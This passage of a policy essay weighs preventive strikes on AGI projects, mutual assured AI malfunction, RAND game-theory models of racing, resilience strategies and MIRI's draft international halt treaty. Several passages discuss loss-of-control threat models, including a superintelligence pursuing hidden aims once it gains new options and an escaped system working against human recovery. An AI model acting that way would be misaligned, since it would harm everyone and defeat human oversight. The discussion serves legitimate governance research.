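None of the countries in these cases had nuclear weapons when others attacked or considered attacking them, but China and the United States both do. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over what looks like harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

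### The proposal to consider striking China

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report on what the United States might do if China developed AGI first. It recommends that the government run a scenario exercise to work out what would justify intervening to block Chinese AGI and how it could intervene. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI, and setting up diplomatic channels with China about AI.

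The report's author, Jacob Stokes, argues that if a surprise breakthrough put China close to AGI, the United States should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centres that train and run the system. These strikes could come before China had AGI. According to a South China Morning Post story excerpted in Quick Luddite Notes' *Look who wants to start another war!*, Stokes told an online event that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence would justify such actions.

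He was asking the government to prepare for a decision, not calling for an attack now. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) nevertheless reports that the idea was widely criticized as reckless, but it doesn't name any critics.

There are good reasons for that criticism. CNAS itself argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth, military power and influence, and might fail. If CNAS is right, there may be time to respond without war. CNAS also warns that AGI might not arrive at a single, observable moment. A president might then order an attack too early, because of a false alarm, or too late to make a difference.

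Chinese planners could apply the same reasoning to American data centres, and may have more cause to, since American companies are ahead. An American exercise might clarify the risks, but openly discussing strikes could persuade China to hide its projects or prepare its own attack.

Some strategists propose using the threat of sabotage as a standing deterrent, an approach called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr (2026) prefers mutual restraint and assurance to threats of preventive war.

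### Precaution for war and against it

Precaution can seem to justify a preventive war. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind describes a discussion in November 2001 about whether Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1 percent chance of this, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". After the September 11 attacks, American leaders promised to strike potential adversaries before they attacked, according to a RAND study for the US Air Force. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly because of weapons that turned out not to exist.

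Cheney's rule closely resembles Neil Manson's catastrophe principle, in which the mere possibility of disaster is enough to demand action. In the simple model, a 1 percent chance that a rival's AI will reduce a country's chance of winning by 30 points produces an expected fall of 0.3 points, far below the 7.8 needed for war. If leaders treat that 1 percent chance as a certainty, the expected fall becomes 30 points and they attack.

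The economist John Quiggin used precaution to reach the opposite conclusion. Wars often go disastrously wrong in ways nobody foresaw, so he thought the burden of proof should fall on those who want to start one. Jessica Stern and Jonathan Wiener, in *Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006), observed that the US government had embraced precaution against terrorists while resisting it in environmental policy. They argued that a measure against one risk can create others, as when a war kills civilians and helps terrorists recruit. They wanted governments to compare all these risks before acting.

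The same conflict arises over AI. There may be a 1 percent chance that a Chinese lead would end in domination, and a 1 percent chance that bombing Chinese data centres would lead to nuclear war. Cheney's rule then both requires the attack, to prevent domination, and forbids it, to avoid nuclear war.

Quiggin has the better argument in most cases, because a preventive attack brings certain harm now to avoid a danger that may never arrive, and the attacker loses the chance to learn more. But his argument doesn't rule out every attack. If a government had strong evidence that a rival could soon destroy it, and could stop the project without much risk of a wider war, waiting might be more dangerous. The evidence and the limited risk would then justify the attack without a special rule for small probabilities.

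### When racing leads to war and when restraint does

A country that races to build AGI can provoke an attack if its rival expects to fall far behind and stay there. The danger is greatest when the rival can see the lead coming and has an easy way to stop it. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about superintelligence in which countries that were losing the race regularly resorted to military conflict. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China already claims the island as its own.

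If the RAND researchers are right, the country that wins the race to AGI may be more likely to attack than the loser, because it will want to keep others from catching up. So a country that races to avoid domination may end up considering attacks on every other country that gets close to AGI.

A country that slows down alone may also be tempted to attack its rival before the gap becomes too large, but resuming development would be a less drastic response. Restraint therefore leads to preventive war mainly if the country waits too long to resume, or if it suddenly discovers that its rival is much further ahead than it thought.

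Shared restraint can reduce the motive for war by slowing the shift in power. In the original example, a rival that expected to lose 10 points a year would attack, but one that expected to lose 5 would not. The slower pace also gives diplomats more time to negotiate and researchers more time to find out whether a decisive advantage is possible.

The benefit depends on each side being able to see what the other is doing. If one country secretly breaks the agreement and gets two years ahead, the other may learn within a week of a loss of power that would otherwise have happened over years. It would then have a stronger reason to attack than if both had raced openly.

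## Deterrence by sabotage and the defensive alternative

A government that fears a rival's AGI could attack without warning, or it could announce what it would attack and hope the threat deters the rival. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose the second course, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project.

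The proposal is meant to avoid both catastrophes. A rival's superintelligence would endanger other governments whether or not the rival kept control of it, so they have reason to stop the project without first deciding which outcome is more likely. If every state expects the others to stop its project, none can dominate the rest, and none has much to gain by rushing past safety checks.

### The strategy and its ladder of escalation

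MAIM is the deterrence part of the three-part strategy. The other two parts are nonproliferation, which would keep advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and competitiveness, which would keep a country from falling behind its rivals in AI. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney support these two aims but doubt that deterrence would work.

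A state would escalate in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally to hostilities that extend beyond AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to explain what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) present MAIM as a way to get through some dangerous years until states can agree on something more stable. It can last even that long only if rivals can see each other's progress, roughly agree on what is forbidden, and stop a forbidden project without starting a war.

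### Seeing a bid for dominance

The most advanced AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Most AI companies also have poor security. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think rivals can currently monitor each other fairly well.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that intelligence agencies may watch the wrong things. A better algorithm can matter as much as more chips, and it is much harder to spot. Senior American officials said DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 surprised them, even though the United States had followed Chinese AI for years.

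American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, or they might miss a real bid until it was too late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in any year the chance that a rival is making a secret bid is 5 percent, and that spies would detect a real bid 90 percent of the time but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. Only about a third of their alarms would be correct.

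Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a false alarm does more harm when the policy is to act on alarms.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to allow them. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis calls this circular because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but can't get them unless the threat is believable. He thinks the state might have to threaten other targets first, which other states would have good reason to resist as blackmail.

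### Agreeing on what is forbidden

Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human researchers. But the shift from AI that helps human researchers to AI that replaces them may be gradual. A country could hand over slightly more of the work each month, and no single month's change would seem to justify an attack.

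Abecassis adds that a model built to be good at programming will probably be better at AI research too, even if its makers didn't intend it. They may not know in advance how much better, and they can improve the model further after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. IAPS's Oscar Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries, which are deterred even though nobody has said exactly when NATO would shoot one down. But two governments could honestly disagree about whether the same AI project was dangerous, while everyone can recognise a nationwide blackout or a plane in the wrong airspace.

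Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. Abecassis thinks it might happen too fast for that. He would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power needed for the most capable models. Those are easier to monitor, but deterrence would then prevent advanced AI altogether and postpone its benefits.

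### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

Sabotage, like bombing, may only delay a project, since developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model. Abecassis has seen players representing the United States and China sabotage each other's projects in tabletop exercises. Progress slowed on both sides, but he had not yet seen it stop.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat of sabotage was credible. Mazarr later summarised their argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is easier to disrupt, since powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

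Rehman and colleagues also pointed out that a state that gives in loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose if it carried on and suffered sabotage. It may as well carry on. A small calculation shows when this objection holds. Let *V* be what success is worth to the state, *q* the chance that its project survives sabotage, and *k* what it loses if sabotage succeeds, compared with never having tried. The state gains by trying when:

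*qV* > (1 − *q*)*k*

If *k* is zero, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. If the project has a one-in-five chance of surviving, *k* must be more than a quarter of *V* to deter the state. When *V* is permanent security or world domination, losing an expensive project probably isn't enough of a deterrent. The threat would have to include wider harm, which makes war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that *k* is already substantial. A state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. It would also reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate, which would give other states a chance to prepare. They think MAIM is useful even if it only slows a bid for dominance or pushes a state towards safer methods. That position is easier to defend than the claim that MAIM would deter every state from making such a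 bid.

*V* can also change, because part of superintelligence's value comes from the fear that someone else will get it first. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would also be willing to limit its own AI in return for an American slowdown. The United States would then have less to gain by carrying on.

### Keeping sabotage from becoming war

A larger threat can deter a state that threatens sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than a nuclear response.

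The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Mazarr thinks nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. He and his co-authors had warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja say critics take the nuclear comparison too literally. MAIM does not depend on retaliation, or even on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. They compare MAIM instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This comparison is not very reassuring, because the 2025 attacks on Iran only delayed its programme and did not prevent another war, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

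Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that making AI projects very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage could make matters worse, because only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. MAIM therefore works best when states leave their projects somewhat exposed. Delaney lists stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that MAIM's supporters might favour. But weak security also helps criminals and terrorists steal models, which the strategy's nonproliferation part is meant to prevent.

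Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that seeking total dominance is the aggressive act, and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They also think states would attack threatening AI projects anyway, so an agreed ladder of responses can only calm the situation. This is a good defence if governments already see such projects as threats worth attacking, but Mazarr sees no sign that either the American or the Chinese government does. If he is right, a public doctrine of sabotage might lead them to fear something they would otherwise have left alone.

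### How MAIM bears on misalignment

Supporters of MAIM sometimes present it as a prediction of what states will do and sometimes as a recommendation. Delaney separates the two and estimates how likely the prediction is to be true by multiplying three probabilities, using the example of an American lead.

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence: about 70 percent.
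2. Given that, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months: about 60 percent.
3. Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war: about 60 percent.

The result is about 25 percent, based on his personal judgements. His second step also leaves out the outcome supporters most want, in which the threat works and nobody has to attack.

Whether states should follow MAIM depends heavily on how hard alignment is. Delaney calculates the value of a successful slowdown as the chance of solving alignment given the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future that the United States and China share. He calculates the value of an American race as the chance of solving alignment without that time, multiplied by the value of a future under American dominance.

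Suppose MAIM leads either to a slowdown or to nuclear war, and someone values an American-led future at 1, a shared future at 0.8, and both nuclear war and a loss of control at 0. If the chance of solving alignment is 80 percent in a race and 90 percent with a slowdown, racing is worth 0.8 and the slowdown 0.72, so racing is better even if MAIM carries no risk of war. If the chances are 30 and 60 percent, racing is worth 0.3 and the slowdown 0.48, so MAIM is better as long as its chance of ending in nuclear war is less than 37.5 percent. All these figures are invented for illustration.

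MAIM would discourage the method of building superintelligence that its supporters consider most likely to end in a loss of control, but it would not ensure that anyone used the extra time well. Some forms of sabotage could increase the danger. One defender of the proposal, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that stealing a rival's model counts as a mild form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between states. But the theft would also give a second government the same model, with any hidden faults.

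### Strategies for surviving the race

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller (2026) want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many choices open as possible afterwards, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Mueller also worked on the 2025 critique of MAIM.

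Cold War strategists reasoned that a country whose nuclear weapons could survive an attack did not need to fire first. Frelinger and Mueller apply similar thinking to AI. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. If this worked, a rival would gain less by attacking, and the United States would have less to fear from a rival that got ahead.

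Mazarr's related proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements:

- the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and show restraint in how they use AI;
- the United States watches closely for foreign progress, misuse and loss of control;
- it keeps investing so that it does not fall far behind;
- it prepares the whole of society for AI-related harm, through stronger infrastructure and cybersecurity, disaster recovery, and work on alignment and control.

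He considers the last element the most important. It includes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities, which is almost the opposite of what MAIM requires. It may also make his first element harder to achieve, since China can't confirm that a data centre is harmless without knowing where it is.

Mazarr's case depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. Even if a system were brilliant, people would need time to validate its discoveries and factories would need time to build its inventions. If he is right, there may never be a moment when one country is about to dominate the rest, and societies will have time to adapt. But if automated research produces a sudden leap, defences built for the previous year's AI may be of little use.

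Neither RAND strategy requires developers to slow down, so neither directly gives alignment researchers more time. They could help indirectly, because a government that believes it can survive coming second has less reason to skip safety tests. Mazarr also expects early warnings, including cases in which AI systems cause harm on their own, and a resilient society might contain such incidents and learn from them.

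In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) likewise argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive national AI strategy. But resilience helps most with disasters that end, such as a cyberattack on a power grid or an epidemic that can be contained. A superintelligence that had escaped control could keep working against people's efforts to recover.

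### When both sides would rather slow down

Two RAND studies use game theory to analyze when rivals would choose to cooperate. The first, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. In the model, exactly one of them develops AGI first. The letters below are defined separately from those in earlier calculations.

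- *A* is the value of being first.
- *B* is the value of being second, which is still positive because the technology spreads.
- *c* is a cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. It covers misaligned AI, misuse and war between great powers.
- *x* is the chance that a country keeping to the baseline still comes first when its rival accelerates. It is below one half.

When both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. The expected payoffs to one country are:

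| | Its rival keeps to the baseline | Its rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps to the baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| It accelerates | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

Each country is always better off by *c* if neither accelerates than if both do. But each may still be tempted to accelerate. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, and being first is worth *A* − *B* more than being second. The reward for accelerating is therefore (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

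If that reward is greater than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries accelerate. If it is smaller than *c*, each country prefers the baseline as long as the other keeps to it too. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, the reward is 20, so both countries accelerate if *c* is below 20.

| Outcome for the country | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
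| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| It keeps to the baseline alone | 30 | 10 |

Even with the higher cost, a country should accelerate if it expects its rival to, because it will bear the shared cost either way. Keeping to the baseline is better if the chance that the rival does the same is greater than the reward divided by the cost, which here is 20/30, or about 67 percent. Cooperation requires less trust when the danger is greater. If *c* were 100, the threshold would be 20 percent.

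The other strategies can also change the game. With a shared cost of 10, suppose the threat of sabotage makes acceleration less effective and raises *x* from 0.25 to 0.4. The reward falls to 8, and shared caution becomes stable. Resilience could have the same effect by making second place less frightening. If *B* rises from 20 to 70, the reward falls to 7.5. Safety research that makes acceleration less dangerous lowers *c*, so it could tempt countries to race again. It may still be worth doing because it makes the disaster less likely.

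Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds. Let *p* be the chance that nobody develops AGI in a given round. Until somebody does, a country earns *C* each round if both are cautious and *F* if it alone accelerates. If each country must stick to one pace until AGI arrives, neither gains by abandoning shared caution when:

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

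With the original numbers and a shared cost of 10, the second bracket equals 10. Shared caution then has to earn about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone if there is a 90 percent chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and 10 more if the chance is 50 percent. So cooperation is easier while AGI still seems distant, but it can't last on these terms if companies earn more in the meantime by going faster, as many seem to expect.

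If countries can change pace each round, each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. This threat can sustain cooperation when AGI is far enough away and countries do better per round when both are cautious than when both race, but a country can punish only the cheating it detects.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a one-shot game where each can sabotage the other. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging whatever the other does, so both sabotage and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, hope the threat of sabotage will hold both sides back.

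Root then adds repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible. Each addition makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds dangers that build up and threaten both countries, such as misalignment, misuse and the spread of dangerous AI. The two studies treat repetition differently, but in both, a large enough shared risk can make cooperation worthwhile.

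These are models, not observations of how governments behave, and nobody has measured the shared harm. Suppose losing control counts as a loss of 1,000 on the example's scale. Shared caution would then be stable only if accelerating added more than 2 percentage points to the risk. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the total risk of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent. Someone who accepts that figure, and counts no other shared dangers, would still see a prisoner's dilemma. The median AI expert's figure of 3 percent could support either conclusion, depending on how much of that risk comes from accelerating.

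Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing their assumptions could change the result. For example, they assume that the shared loss is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If it were 30 when one accelerates and 60 when both do, a country whose rival accelerated would do better to slow down alone, for a payoff of 10, than to accelerate too, for a payoff of 0.

They also assume that both governments see the same risks. If one thinks the shared cost is 10 and the other thinks it is 30, the first will accelerate no matter what the second does. If the second knows this, it will accelerate too.

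## An enforced international halt and the fear of global tyranny

A government's choice between racing and restraint depends on how much harm it expects from the race. Few people expect more than Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. If they are right, a country that rushes to build superintelligence before a dictator does only hastens its own people's deaths.

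### Why the builder would not matter

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, and Soares is its president. They think an AI's unintended aims may look harmless until the system has new options. They compare this to the human taste for sweetness, which evolved because it led people to energy-rich food, but people later invented sweeteners with almost no calories. A superintelligence might likewise pursue its own aims in ways that have little to do with its training and leave no room for humans.

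Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive the first failure with a superintelligence to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair after launch. A careful American company and a careless Chinese one would both face this problem, and neither knows how to solve it. Both would lose control, so there would be little danger of an authoritarian victory.

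In a March 2023 Time article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, Yudkowsky proposed a worldwide limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, with no exception for militaries. The limit would fall as training became more efficient, and governments would track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs, though he later denied proposing a nuclear first strike. Accepting that risk makes sense if some people would survive a nuclear war but nobody would survive a superintelligence.

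### What changes at 20 or 10 percent

Many people who fear AI are much less certain than Yudkowsky. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20 percent chance of catastrophe.

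An invented example shows how these lower figures affect the claim that it doesn't matter who builds superintelligence. Suppose that losing control of a superintelligence always kills everyone, which counts as a loss of 1. A rival that keeps control always imposes a permanent dictatorship, which counts as a loss of 0.5, and the home country never imposes one.

| Chance that the builder loses control | Expected loss if the home country builds it | Expected loss if the rival builds it |
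|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.55 |

At 95 percent, it makes almost no difference who wins. At 10 percent, a rival's victory is more than five times as bad as the home country's, and most of the loss comes from the dictatorship.

The case for airstrikes also weakens if losing control of superintelligence is less likely. Suppose a foreign data centre has an even chance of producing superintelligence if left alone, and nuclear war is half as bad as extinction. If the chance of losing control is 95 percent, destroying the data centre is worth up to a 95 percent risk of starting a nuclear war. If the chance of losing control is 10 percent, the acceptable risk of war is also 10 percent. If the data centre has only a one-in-ten chance of producing superintelligence, these limits fall to 19 and 2 percent. Someone who disagrees with Yudkowsky only about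 the probability of losing control could therefore find his enforcement policy reckless.

A treaty that stops everyone is easier to defend at these lower figures, because it stops the rival as well. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They point out that regulators of nuclear power and other industries demand strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. But a rule against any 10 percent risk of catastrophe would also forbid a treaty that carried a 10 percent risk of war or lasting tyranny. Their argument therefore also depends on their claim that the treaty is less dangerous than the race.

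### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team published the full text of a possible treaty, with commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead it together. They would be the first members of an executive council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs inspections.

The draft limits training by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

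- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model. This is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must hand over their code and data for review, use only approved methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model freely.

People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The technical body could make exceptions for self-driving cars, medicine and other uses it considered safe.

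To enforce these limits, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them to run permitted AI. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

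The limits on research are more intrusive. The draft would ban work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also ban work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. Nobody could fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad.

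Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think it is unavoidable. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a developer would need only a twenty-seventh as much. By then, inspectors would have to monitor anyone with more than about half the computing power of one H100 chip to keep the same protection, and the limit would soon fall low enough to cover home computers.

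The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be long enough to solve alignment. They would lift the restrictions only after researchers had solved alignment problems successfully for years and agreed on which methods work.

### Countries that refuse

Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone might delay the most advanced AI by about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China stopped but let everyone else continue, another country might catch up in a couple of years. Their draft agreement therefore applies even to countries that never sign it.

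At first the pressure to join would be economic. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, while countries that joined could buy and use chips under supervision. A member could withdraw with a year's notice but would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machinery.

If sanctions and diplomacy failed, members could use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres. They would have to explain each attack publicly and end it once the danger had passed, and they could not use it to annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate. These measures resemble the sabotage that MAIM threatens, except that most of the world would have agreed to them in advance.

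The country under attack might not have agreed to the halt. If it had nuclear weapons, bombing its data centres would carry the same dangers as any other preventive attack on a nuclear power. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence against an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that training an AI is one.

Enforcement against the two leading powers is weaker. The council must reach consensus to order an urgent inspection of a suspected site or to find that a member has broken the rules. As the only initial members, the United States and China could each block both. Each would have to rely on its own spies, and on the knowledge that refusing an inspection would look like guilt.

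### How MIRI compares a halt with the alternatives

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, published six months before the draft treaty, Barnett and Scher (2025) used their own judgement to rate a halt against three other futures. In the first, the US government runs a national project to build superintelligence and dominate its rivals, as Leopold Aschenbrenner has proposed. In the second, private companies carry on under light regulation. In the third, governments slow one another down by threatening sabotage.

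| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The national project scores badly on lock-in even though it is meant to prevent authoritarian rule. It would give one government the means to force others into an American-led order, and whoever controlled it might seize power at home. People who support racing because they fear dictatorship should find that troubling, though they could reasonably answer that they trust American institutions more than MIRI does.

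The table rates tyranny as no less likely under a halt than under light regulation. But in the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues argue that the present course carries far more danger of authoritarianism than a halt. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed orders, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control it. The two views are compatible if light regulation doesn't last, since the comparison would then depend on what replaces it. Barnett and Scher do expect governments to become more involved as AI grows more powerful.

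### When enforcement is the catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument that survival might require extreme surveillance. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

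Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, thousands would. Ordinary policing catches most criminals after the crime, which would be too late. Governments would have to see almost everything everyone did to prevent attacks.

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He also thinks some black balls, technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, would require effective global government, because countries might otherwise race or attack one another. He doesn't recommend building either now, and he acknowledges that doing so could make a global dictatorship more likely or harder to remove. A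 society might need this power before it knows whether there is a black ball, and might be unable to take the power back if there isn't one.

Training the most capable AI models takes huge numbers of scarce chips, so AI doesn't yet fit the example of the homemade bomb. It would fit much better if algorithms improved until a home computer could train such models.

The investor Peter Thiel thinks the fear of catastrophe is itself the danger. In lectures and interviews, including a 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, he has used the biblical figure of the Antichrist to describe a ruler who gains control of the world by promising peace and safety. Such a ruler would talk constantly about nuclear war, climate change or AI, and offer world government as the only escape. Thiel has cited Bostrom's paper as an example of where this thinking leads.

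Thiel is right that emergencies help governments gain powers they may not give up. But he explains why someone might want to exploit a treaty and says little about whether they would succeed. Fear of China could serve a would-be dictator just as well as fear of extinction. Douthat also suggested to Thiel that the surveillance and military technology he invests in, including that of his company Palantir, could be useful to the ruler he warns about.

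Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, makes a more practical case against global control in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). He supports international agreements against some malicious uses of AI, but considers a global regulator unwise and unlikely to work. Many countries would refuse to give up AI while their adversaries developed it, so he wants the United States to keep talking to other governments but also match its adversaries' capabilities.

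A halt could fail because countries cheat or because its enforcers become tyrants, but it is harder for both to happen fully at once, because inspectors too weak to find a secret data centre are probably too weak to run the world. The worst combination would be an authority that bullies ordinary people and small countries while a great power cheats, and the vetoes in MIRI's draft make that easier to imagine.

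### Past treaties and the difference between chips and people

Governments have accepted international arms inspections without forming a world state. They still run their own countries and openly disagree with one another. The 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared facilities with cameras, sensors and seals. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments have declared 97 production sites, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them.

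The world has also survived several failures of these treaties. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined, withdrew and tested a bomb. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. If one superintelligence could kill everyone, a comparable failure would defeat the purpose of a halt, so its enforcers would have a reason to go further than the IAEA ever has.

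Even so, monitoring chips is much narrower than monitoring people. An inspector can check a data centre without knowing what any citizen reads or says, and MIRI's draft treaty would leave almost everyone's computer alone. It would also leave the United States and China as independent rivals with a veto over each other. Bryan Caplan's fear of permanent totalitarianism was mainly about a single world government, which the treaty would not create. Smaller countries might still see the treaty as a cartel run by the United States and China.

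The research ban weakens this defence, because enforcing it means watching researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think only hundreds may be critical to the most advanced systems. Attendance at the main AI conferences is about 70,000, and millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of the field. A government that wanted to abuse the ban could start by watching the small group and then extend the surveillance to the larger ones.

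American law has not settled how far such a ban could go. Since 1946, it has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law violates free speech.

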